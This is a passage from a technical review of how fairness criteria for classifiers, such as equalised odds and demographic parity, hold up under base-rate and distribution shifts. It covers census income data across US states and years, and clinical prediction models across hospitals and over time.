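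On Adult, re-tuning almost removed the gap in selection rates at every base rate they tried:

| Base rates after the shift | Gap, old rule | Gap, re-tuned | Accuracy, old rule | Accuracy, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | not given | 0.806 |

The loss in accuracy was small when the base rates were close and larger when they were far apart. In the first row, the old rule produced a 15-point gap between men and women, although their base rates were only 5 points apart. If their error rates had been equal, the gap could have been at most 5 points. Most of it must therefore have come from unequal error rates, which would stay the same under the old rule in any new population of this kind.

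### A criterion that follows the base rate

Biswas and Mukherjee use proportional equality, a criterion designed to change with the population. It holds when the groups' selection rates are in the same ratio as their current base rates. With base rates of 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, it requires the lender to select people from A at 2.5 times the rate for B. After B's base rate doubles, it requires 1.25 times. At the common operating point (0.3, 0.7), the ratio of selection rates is 1.32 before the shift and 1.09 after it, so equalised odds doesn't satisfy proportional equality in either case.

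Their method, CAPE, trains ten classifiers for each group, on samples with base rates from 5 to 95 per cent. For a new population, it estimates each group's base rate without using outcomes, then applies the classifier whose selection rate is closest to that estimate.

CAPE was trained on COMPAS records from 2013 and tested on records from 2014. In these records, the share of defendants with a new arrest rose from 33 to 64 per cent among white defendants and from 49 to 71 per cent among black defendants. An ordinary classifier still predicted new arrests at close to the 2013 rates, for 28 per cent of white and 54 per cent of black defendants. CAPE predicted them for 61 and 62 per cent. It also had smaller gaps between the two groups, 8 points in the false positive rate and 3 in the true positive rate, compared with 13 and 29 for the ordinary classifier.

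Proportional equality is not enough on its own. One of the other methods tested came closer to the right ratio than CAPE did, but its FPR was above 90 per cent in both groups. Biswas and Mukherjee therefore also compare each group's selection rate with its base rate, which shows when a classifier selects nearly everybody.

### An accidental shift in the COMPAS data

The jump between 2013 and 2014 probably comes from the error that inflated the base rates in ProPublica's data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, ProPublica's two-year file includes people screened after 1 April 2014 only if they were arrested again. Biswas and Mukherjee seem to have worked from this file, judging by the number of records they used. It contains 879 black and white defendants screened after that date, who would make up nearly half of the 1,809 records for 2014. Without them, the base rates for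 2014 would be roughly 33 per cent for white defendants and 40 per cent for black defendants, so neither would have risen much, if at all.

The test still has some value despite the error, because CAPE coped with a large change in the file it was given. But it is poor evidence that base rates among real defendants can double in a year. Biswas and Mukherjee concede that the changes in their real data may not be base-rate shifts alone.

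The error is more useful as a check on the drift formulas, because nobody designed it to satisfy the assumption. Removing the extra people lowers the base rate and leaves everyone else's scores unchanged. FPR can't change, because all the extra people were positives. TPR could change but barely does, because 62 per cent of the extra people had a higher-risk score, compared with 63 per cent of the other positives.

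| | Black, original file | Black, corrected | White, original file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The PPV formula gives the same PPVs of 55 and 49 per cent when applied to the corrected base rates and the original error rates. The selection rate for all defendants falls from 46.0 to 43.3 per cent, as the formula implies. This is a more natural test than resampling, but still an easy one, because there was little reason for the extra people's features to differ. They came from the same county, and the same courts had screened them within the same two years.

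### Fairness as stability

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability, which so far has been a property that a fairness criterion may or may not have. Under this definition, a classifier is fair if its predictions change little when the make-up of the population changes. Different population changes give different fairness criteria.

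The simplest change is in the sizes of the groups, while the people within each group stay the same. In their example, a model selects 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. If the second group's share of the population is s, the overall selection rate is

0.8 − 0.4s.

The overall selection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group's share of the population grows from 0 to 100 per cent. The slope is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, so the overall rate stays constant exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

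For equal opportunity, they change the second group's share of the positives instead. They hold fixed the overall base rate and the features of positives and negatives within each group. If s is now the second group's share of the positives, the overall TPR is

TPR of the first group + s × (TPR of the second group − TPR of the first group),

which is constant exactly when the two TPRs are equal.

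This second change is a group-wise base-rate shift. Group A originally had 100 positives and group B had 40. If each had 70 instead, and the negatives stayed the same, A's base rate would fall from 50 to 41 per cent and B's would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. With a TPR of 0.7 in both groups, the lender would still select 98 of the 140 positives.

Demographic parity is therefore stable when groups grow or shrink, but generally not when their base rates change. This fits the results of Asiaee and Aryan, whose theorem about equalised odds also allows the groups' sizes to change. Under the new definition, an institution still has to choose a criterion, but it now does so by deciding which population changes its decisions should withstand. That may be easier for a bank about to open branches in a new region than for a court.

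Taturyan and colleagues also offer a training method that keeps the overall rate close to a chosen target, whatever the mix of groups. It combines 30 models, each trained on data with different group weights, and doesn't need a person's group to make a decision. On Adult and COMPAS, where they simulated the changes by reweighting the data, it kept closer to the target than the other methods. On Adult, the accuracy of all the methods was within half a percentage point under equal opportunity, but under demographic parity the new method lost more accuracy than the others at the strictest settings.

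They then trained it on income data from California and applied it to 11 other states. It again stayed closest to the target, but its selection rate still varied somewhat with the share of white residents. Taturyan and colleagues attributed this to real states differing in more than the sizes of their racial groups.

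## US census data: adjusted classifiers across states and years

In a simulated base-rate shift, nothing else about the population changes, but a lender that opens in a new state cannot be sure of that. Researchers can test classifiers on real differences between places and years with the American Community Survey (ACS), the yearly US Census Bureau survey behind the ACSIncome data. Ding and colleagues used it to build five prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has a job, lives at the same address as a year ago, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has separate data for every year from 2014 to 2018 in all 50 states and Puerto Rico.

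Post-processing has done at least as well as the more elaborate methods researchers have compared it with, when tested on the population it was tuned for. Its results are much less predictable when it is applied to another state.

### Post-processing against fairness in training

Many researchers assumed that post-processing was too simple to be the best method, and hundreds of papers proposed improvements, such as changing the training data or building the fairness condition into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that two mistakes had distorted comparisons with post-processing. A new method could look better simply because its underlying model predicted better, or because researchers allowed it a small gap in error rates while requiring post-processing to close the gap completely.

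Cruz and Hardt compare the underlying models by "unprocessing" them. They take the scores of a model trained to be fair and set each group's threshold to maximise accuracy. This shows how well the model would predict without the fairness constraint.

To compare methods at the same gap, they post-process to a chosen tolerance, using a linear program over the groups' operating points, as Jiang and Dobriban later did. The program only limits the gaps in TPR and FPR, so the groups do not have to share one point and the better-predicted groups give up less accuracy. In one example, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

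On each ACS task, they trained 1,000 models with the four largest racial groups and another 1,000 with only white and black respondents. Each set of 1,000 covered 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each. A further 1,000 models, trained on a national survey of medical care, brought the study to six data sets, 11 tasks and 11,000 models. On each task, they picked the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and post-processed it to a range of tolerances in steps of 0.01.

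On every task, this one adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every tolerance, within the margin of statistical error. The thresholds usually took a few seconds to compute, while one of the best methods of fair training took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Ding and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that nothing would beat threshold adjustment on their data, because a well-tuned set of decision trees probably gives scores close to each person's true probability.

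Fair training can still be useful. On three of the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate scores came from a model that had used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such methods sometimes make decisions fairer by producing better scores. Two tasks were easy tests when limited to white and black respondents, because their error-rate gaps were below 0.01 before any adjustment. The medical survey had fewer than 50,000 records, and its margins of error were wide.

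### When training with the constraint does better

Earlier theory had suggested the opposite. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which post-processing does no better than chance, even though an accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds exists. In one of these cases, adapted here to lending, a lender knows only whether each of 200 applicants belongs to group C or D and whether they have savings.

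| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, savings | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Group C, no savings | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Group D, savings | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Group D, no savings | 2 | 72 | 3% |

A classifier trained only for accuracy approves everybody with a better than even chance of repaying, which means all of C and nobody in D, and makes 20 mistakes. Because its decisions depend only on the applicant's group, post-processing can equalise the error rates only by giving all 200 people the same chance of a loan, which makes half the decisions wrong. A classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds would approve the people with savings and refuse the rest. It would make 40 mistakes, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

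Tang and Zhang (2022) proved a general version in *Attainability and Optimality*. Post-processing a yes-or-no classifier amounts to training with the fairness constraint plus an extra condition. Among members of a group who got the same original decision, positives and negatives must have the same chance of being selected in the end. This condition can only remove options, so if both approaches minimise the same loss, training with the fairness constraint alone does at least as well.

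Cruz and Hardt's results don't contradict this, because they adjusted scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The lender in the example could keep the four chances of repaying in the last column as scores. With a threshold of 80 per cent for C and 20 per cent for D, it would approve exactly the people with savings. Hardt and colleagues had shown that post-processing a perfect score gives the best possible equalised-odds classifier. Tang and Zhang acknowledge this and describe the two results as complementary.

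A score can also lose the information when the model must be very simple, as in a second case from Woodworth and colleagues. If the model can use only one feature, it uses the group, because group predicts repayment slightly better than savings do. Everybody in C then has one score and everybody in D has another, so no choice of thresholds can separate people with savings from people without them. A lender that uses a short scorecard has reason to worry about this, but one with a large data set and a flexible model has little.

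The theorem also compares the best classifiers each approach could find, but in practice training often doesn't find them. Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the optimal fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general. In Tang and Zhang's experiments, post-processing came closest to equalised odds but didn't have the lowest error.

### From one state to another

All of those comparisons used the same population for adjusting and testing. Ding and colleagues also trained income models on one state, adjusted each model's thresholds to equalise selection rates between racial groups there, and tested the adjusted models on the 49 other states. Accuracy and the gap in selection rates both varied widely, and either could go up or down. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state often didn't satisfy it in other states.

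Ding and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds that equalised TPR, and the results were just as unpredictable. This second test is better evidence about the cause, because a shift in base rates alone can open a gap in selection rates but, as Asiaee and Aryan proved, leaves each group's TPR unchanged. If the TPR gap really changed, then high earners of the same race must have had different features in different states, perhaps different jobs or levels of education. Some of the variation is probably noise, since a state with few black residents has very few black high earners from whom to estimate a TPR. They did not test equalised odds.

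An institution that works across the whole country can adjust its model once or state by state. Ding and colleagues compared the two for demographic parity on the income task:

| | Accuracy | Selection rate, white minus black |
|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| One national model, adjusted | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| A model for each state | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| A model for each state, adjusted | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

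The state models were about a point more accurate, and both approaches nearly closed the national gap. Because the national figure is an average, a single pair of thresholds can equalise selection rates across the country and still leave gaps of opposite sign in Ohio and Texas. The loss of accuracy from the adjustment also varied by state, from less than one point to nearly five.

### From 2014 to 2018

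Results varied much less across years than across states. Ding and colleagues adjusted US-wide income models on data from 2014 and applied them to data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the gaps in selection rate and TPR stayed essentially constant, with or without the adjustment.

This is a mild test because the four years included no recession and a national sample averages out changes in individual states. Chen and colleagues applied state models trained on 2014 data to the same states' 2018 data, and found examples in which accuracy fell and the gap in selection rates grew.

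Over a longer period the base rate changes a lot, partly because the tasks define a high income as more than $50,000 in every year. About 24 per cent of people earned more than that in 1994, compared with 37 per cent of the ACSIncome sample in 2018. Ding and colleagues tried different cut-offs on the 1994 data and found that equalising selection rates or TPR reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. The same fairness rule may therefore reduce accuracy more as wages rise and the median income gets closer to $50,000.

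Newer and larger data sets did not close the gaps by themselves either. An ordinary model trained on 49,531 people from 1994 had a TPR of 58.0 per cent for white high earners and 46.5 per cent for black high earners. For a model trained on 1.6 million people from 2018, the rates were 66.5 and 51.7 per cent. The TPR rose for both groups, but the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points.

### Base rates or different people?

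Later work supports the view that states differ in more than their base rates. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses income data from New York and South Dakota as a test case because both the mix of people and the chance that a person with given features earns more than $50,000 differ between the two states. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tests ways to carry statistical estimates from one state to another, and uses the ACS income data as a stress test because the differences between states are hard to model. Even its improved confidence intervals missed the true value too often in several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Both papers are about prediction or estimation, so they provide no direct evidence about fairness gaps.

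Results on the health insurance task are more mixed. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained classifiers on Californian data and tested them in eight states. Its new method had the best fairness ratio in every state. It also had the best F1 score, a measure that combines TPR and PPV, in five of them, but not in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people in the data have public insurance. A lower base rate reduces PPV even if nothing else changes. But the shift isn't purely in base rates, because states also have different rules about who qualifies for public insurance, so a person with the same age and income may have it in California and not in Texas.

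Taturyan and colleagues' experiment shows that meeting a strict fairness limit in the state used for training gives little protection in other states. They trained on California and tested on 11 other states, holding a post-processing method and a fair-training method to the same limit. In the new states, both methods selected a smaller share of people where more of the residents were white. The test varied the states' racial make-up, though, and didn't isolate the effect of their base rates.

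An institution that has outcome records from the new state can separate the two causes with the selection-rate identity. In the earlier example, group B's selection rate rose from 38 to 46 per cent when its base rate doubled and its error rates stayed the same. If the lender instead selects 52 per cent of the group in the new state, the change in base rate accounts for 8 of the 14 extra points. The other 6 come from changed error rates, which no correction for base rates would remove.

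### Post-processing in eight domains

Census data is unusually plentiful and clean. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested post-processing on a wider range of problems, using ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the open-source Fairlearn package. Narla ran eight evaluations, two of them on the same law school data, and applied demographic parity and equalised odds separately. The table shows the gap each constraint was meant to close, before and after post-processing, for one type of model (gradient-boosted decision trees).

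| Data | Groups | Selection rate gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 0.857 → 0.571 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| ACS income | race | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school | race | 0.351 → 0.030 | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Consumer loans | income band | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Farm loans | business type | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Medical survey | race | 0.092 → 0.013 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
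| School maths | sex | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

Narla found that post-processing tended to help where the original gap was large. Across all models tested, the demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. The published figures show a similar pattern for equalised odds, where the gap narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2 and in 3 of the 7 that started below 0.1.

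Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. The ACS income test had 20,000 records, but one racial group had five people and another had 25. In a group of five, a single decision moves the selection rate by 20 points, and the reported gap is always between the two most extreme groups. Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, which removed 30 of the 20,000 records. The constraint then cut the gap from 0.302 to 0.078 instead of widening it. With the same check on COMPAS and the income data, the success rate for large gaps rose from 9 in 14 to 13 in 14.

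The last failure instead occurred because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that had trained the model. The random forest, one type of model, fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. On the school data, the random forest's selection-rate gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with these thresholds, but fell to 0.007 with thresholds chosen on separate records. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by keeping only the largest racial groups and choosing thresholds on separate data, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and Narla's.

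The evidence that post-processing harms models that are already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from four cases in two sets of loan data, and the three increases in the selection-rate gap were small (from 0.005 to 0.016, from 0.009 to 0.031 and from 0.018 to 0.019). A gap near zero cannot fall much, so random error alone will often increase it. The equalised-odds result for farm loans is more worrying because the constraint more than doubled the gap.

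An adjustment could equalise prediction rates across groups and still have a bad result. Before the adjustment, the consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4 per cent. The actual default rate was 20 per cent. The fairness constraint may not have caused this, because the tool also changed the model's objective to balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however rare one of them is. Narla did not test that change on its own.

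Narla also tested a monitor that adds up how far the selection-rate gap exceeds 0.1 over time and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. It flagged 9 of the 21 adjusted models almost immediately, because their gaps had never fallen below 0.1. It flagged five more after a simulated shift had undone part of the improvement. Narla set the shift in advance to undo 60 per cent of each model's improvement, so the test shows that the monitor works but not how quickly fairness decays in practice.

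## Hospitals: when error rates change along with base rates

Published evaluations of medical tests report different error rates where the disease is more common, although doctors often treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. If these rates stayed fixed, a hospital could equalise TPR and FPR across groups once and rely on the result for years, even as base rates changed. But a model that treats groups equally in one hospital often doesn't in another. Whether the rates stay fixed depends on whether the condition causes the features or the features cause the condition, and on what the additional patients are like.

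### Diagnosis and prognosis

Van Amsterdam (2024) distinguishes two kinds of medical prediction by the direction of cause in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In diagnosis, the condition usually causes the features. For example, pneumonia causes a fever, and a stroke changes a brain scan. If pneumonia becomes more common, the fever it causes doesn't have to change. The features of ill people and of healthy people can stay the same, so a pure base-rate shift is plausible.

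In prognosis, the features help cause the outcome. Age and diabetes, for example, raise a person's risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. A rise in the base rate is therefore typically a covariate shift, in which more people have the risky features but the risk for given features stays the same. This usually changes the error rates.

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict which patients will need to be readmitted. High-risk patients have a 60 per cent chance of readmission and low-risk patients a 10 per cent chance. The classifier selects all the high-risk patients for extra care. The table shows what happens if the number of high-risk patients triples.

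| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Positives selected | 24 of 40 | 72 of 80 |
| Negatives selected | 16 of 160 | 48 of 120 |
| TPR | 60% | 90% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |

The hospital uses the same rule, and each kind of patient has the same risk as before, but TPR and FPR both rise by 30 points. If this happened in only one group, it would break equalised odds and leave predictive parity intact, which is the opposite of what a pure base-rate shift does. PPV stays the same here only because everyone selected has the same risk. With several levels of risk above the threshold, PPV could change too, although a calibrated score would still be calibrated.

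Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated score stays calibrated when only the frequency of the features changes, which is the counterpart of Asiaee and Aryan's theorem about error rates. Neither guarantee holds when something else causes both the features and the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so a change in the number of smokers can change both error rates and calibration. Many real models also combine features that the outcome affects with features that it doesn't. A diagnostic model may use both a patient's temperature, which the disease affects, and their age.

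To test the theory, van Amsterdam used a registry of cardiovascular models that other researchers had tested on new patients. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models. AUC is also an incomplete guide to equalised odds. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, AUC doesn't change, but more people cross the threshold and both error rates can change.

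The theory also implies that if a model's error rates and calibration both stay the same at a second hospital, the two hospitals' patients were probably too similar for a demanding test. Stable error rates are more convincing when calibration has changed, because the populations must then have differed.

### Milder cases

Even when disease causes the symptoms, a base rate can rise because a different kind of patient arrives. Clinicians call the mix of patients in a setting its case mix.

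In the earlier example, groups A and B both started at the operating point (0.3, 0.7), and B's base rate doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The new positives were as easy to detect as the old ones. Suppose instead that a screening campaign finds the new positives early, when the disease is milder, and that the classifier detects only 50 per cent of them.

| Group B | Before | After, similar new cases | After, milder new cases |
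|---|---|---|---|
| Positives selected | 28 of 40 | 56 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Negatives selected | 48 of 160 | 36 of 120 | 36 of 120 |
| TPR | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 46% | 42% |
| PPV | 37% | 61% | 57% |

A's TPR is still 70 per cent, so the groups are now ten points apart and equalised odds no longer holds, although the hospital hasn't changed its rule. No kind of patient is less likely to be detected than before. B's TPR fell because a larger share of its positives are mild cases, which are hard to detect, and A's would fall too if it had the same share of mild cases. An auditor with severity records could check whether the classifier treats similar patients differently by comparing patients in A and B at the same stage of disease.

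The method of estimating a new base rate from the selection rate also fails when cases are milder. With the old error rates, the hospital would calculate (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 30 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It can't work out a new threshold for B from its old records either, because they contain few of the mild cases it now has to catch.

A higher base rate can also come with more severe disease. Doctors diagnose some conditions, such as diabetes, using a cut-off on a continuous scale, and patients close to the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. If blood sugar rises across a population, more people cross the cut-off, and those above it are further above it on average. Those still below it are closer to it than before, so TPR and FPR both rise. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this by moving a population's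 average while the cut-off stays fixed, and finds that sensitivity and specificity can vary by 30 per cent. A test developed on patients whom specialists already suspect have a disease will therefore typically miss more cases, and raise fewer false alarms, when family doctors use it for screening.

### Evidence from 6,909 test evaluations

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) present the largest body of evidence on this in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. They collected 6,909 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the evaluations where the disease was most common with those where it was least common.

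In the quarter with the highest base rates, the odds that a test detected an ill person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. Applying these ratios to a classifier with an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.7 would raise the FPR to about 0.48 and the TPR to about 0.77. Murad and colleagues also cite earlier work on 23 meta-analyses in which some changes reached 40 percentage points. In that work, specificity again tended to be lower where disease was more common, but sensitivity followed no clear pattern.

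These comparisons are between different studies and don't follow one test as a disease spread. Differences in severity could explain part of the pattern, as could a tendency to use lower thresholds where disease is common. Most of the reviews don't help separate these explanations, because only 14 of the 92 that supplied the data discussed whether the range of patients might have affected accuracy. The evidence is still strong enough to rule out assuming, without checking, that error rates are constant.

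An unreliable diagnosis can produce a similar pattern even when the classifier's real error rates are fixed. Suppose the classifier's real FPR is 0.3 and its real TPR is 0.7 in both A and B, which have 200 people each and base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. An auditor treats the diagnosis as the truth, but it is wrong for a random 5 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the healthy. In A, 95 ill people and 5 healthy ones have a positive diagnosis. The classifier selects 68 of these 100, so its measured TPR is 68 per cent. In B, 38 ill people and 8 healthy ones have a positive diagnosis. The classifier selects 29 of these 46, so its measured TPR is 63 per cent.

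The auditor would report a five-point gap that doesn't exist. If B's base rate doubled, the measured gap would shrink to about one point, and the hospital might get credit for an improvement it hadn't made. The example also understates the auditor's difficulties, because it assumes every patient gets a diagnosis, including those the classifier labels negative.

### From general to cardiac intensive care

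*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether post-processing still works when the patients change. The study trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days, using data from their first 24 hours. The training patients came from the general medical, surgical and trauma units of one American hospital, and the new patients from its two cardiac units.

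They adjusted the model's predictions to equalise odds across age groups in the general units, which reduced the gap there to almost zero. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the gap from 0.05 to 0.16. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units before the adjustment. Afterwards, it was 0.8 points in the general units and 11.4 in the cardiac units.

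An adjustment can do harm when the groups' errors follow a different pattern in the new place. The original model served patients aged 45 to 64 comparatively badly in the general units and comparatively well in the cardiac units. If a threshold raises a group's TPR by ten points to offset a disadvantage in one unit, and the group already has a five-point advantage in another, the gap there grows to about 15 points.

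The length of a stay is closer to a prognosis than to a diagnosis, so the causal argument gives a reason to expect error rates to change along with base rates. Schrouff and colleagues used a series of statistical tests to look for the causes. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that the two sets of units matched on everything thought to influence that variable, then checked whether the variable still differed between them. Cardiac patients were older and more often male. Among patients of the same age and sex, the frequency of five other illnesses still differed between the units, as did treatments. The likely common cause is the reason for admission, which the model didn't have.

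Fairness also failed to transfer in their second case, the diagnosis of skin conditions. They trained a model on photographs from an American teledermatology service, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1 percentage point to almost 13.

Some conditions were more common in Colombia and others less common, even among people of the same age and sex. That part of the change resembles a base-rate shift. But the images also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For older women with one common benign growth, for example, the typical case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. Even if a disease looks the same in two countries, the classifier may receive different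 inputs because clinics photograph it differently. The invariance theorem assumes that the recorded features stay the same, so a change of camera can violate that assumption as easily as a change in the disease can.

A hospital can use these tests to look for such changes before it relies on an old fairness result, but it needs some labelled cases from the new setting. With few cases the tests can miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't prove that the old error rates will hold in the new setting.

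### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied transfer on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted three conditions and whether a patient had any finding. For each condition, the fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of patients with the condition whom the model missed. For the prediction of any finding, it was the difference in the share of ill patients whom the model declared healthy.

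On the Boston data, several of the training methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, models that were fairer across age groups in Boston were almost always fairer across age groups elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and groups, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

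One model was trained on X-rays from Stanford to identify healthy patients. On the Stanford X-rays, it wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at nearly the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The share of X-rays with no finding also differed, from 10 per cent in the Stanford data to 40 per cent in the Boston data.

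A base-rate shift alone could not have raised either error rate if the threshold had stayed the same. But Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which depends on the base rate. Some of the change may therefore come from different thresholds rather than different patients. Their results are good evidence that a fairness gap measured at one hospital is a poor guide to the gap at another, but they don't show why.

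They also compared ways of choosing a model when only data from the first hospital is available. Models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the first. This approach requires a choice of models, so it doesn't help a hospital that can only adjust the thresholds of a model it has bought.

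### Where thresholds could help

Some gaps in chest X-ray models look suitable for group thresholds. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 such models, each with one threshold for all patients. When they pooled patients from different hospitals, the typical model had a 21-point difference in FPR between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. The typical difference was 12 points within one hospital and 6 within the other. Part of the pooled gap was therefore a difference between hospitals, which treat racial groups in different proportions. For example, all the Hispanic patients in the comparison came from one hospital.

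The models ranked patients about equally well in every racial group. Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, while the difference in FPR was significant in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. If the groups' ROC curves are the same, separate thresholds can equalise both error rates without randomisation. The evidence for equal curves is limited, though, because the tests would typically have missed AUC differences smaller than about 0.07 or 0.08.

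Equalised odds is harder to achieve across age groups. Even within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, so it would probably require randomised thresholds.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the gaps but did not try to remove them. The racial gap was twice as large at one hospital as at the other, so thresholds that closed it at the first would probably leave or create a gap at the second. Each hospital would need to set its own thresholds.

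A broader review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that sensitivity stayed above 85 per cent in most tests at outside hospitals, but that specificity fell by as much as 24 per cent. A hospital that adopted a model developed elsewhere and checked only equal opportunity could miss a large rise in false alarms.

### Ten years of surgery

Error rates can also drift within one health system. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models across 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. They measured the differences between men and women, and between black and white patients, every three months from 2014 to 2023. The study covers drift in ordinary models, with no fairness adjustment.

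In 2013, all three models had a lower FPR for women. The readmission and pneumonia models also missed a larger share of the women who went on to have these problems, with TPRs 14 and 18 points lower for women than for men, respectively. The FPR gap then grew in all three models. Davis and colleagues also tested versions with an automatic system that recalibrated them whenever predicted risks stopped matching outcomes across all patients.

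| Outcome | FPR gap between men and women in 2013 | Original model, 2014–2023 | Effect of recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | gap grew | gap grew less |
| Readmission | 11.4 points | gap grew | gap returned to about its first level |
| Pneumonia | 9.3 points | gap grew | no clear effect |

A hospital that re-examined its models only when an outcome's base rate changed could have overlooked the drift in the models for death and pneumonia. Death stayed at around 1 per cent of operations overall and pneumonia at around 2 per cent, apart from a disturbance in 2020 when the coronavirus pandemic began. Only readmissions showed a lasting change, falling from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent.

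Recalibration had mixed effects because the system evaluated each model on all patients together, and 91 per cent of the operations were on men. For pneumonia, the updates improved the accuracy of predicted risks more for men than for women. The model's false positive rate had also risen faster for black patients than for white patients, and recalibration lowered it for both groups without closing the gap. A hospital that equalises error rates with group thresholds would face the same problem whenever it updated the scores.

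Few developers of medical AI have tested whether a fairness correction still works on future patients. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify ultrasound images of fetuses. Of these, 27 tested the model at an outside centre and 11 compared its accuracy between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 set a maximum acceptable gap in advance or tested a finalised correction on later patients.

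## Police stops and welfare checks: outcomes recorded only for people selected

The police learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they search that person, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Researchers who test a hospital model, by contrast, usually have an outcome for every patient in their data. An auditor who checks equal opportunity or equalised odds using outcomes only for people who were searched or given loans can get the error rates wrong, even if the population has not changed.

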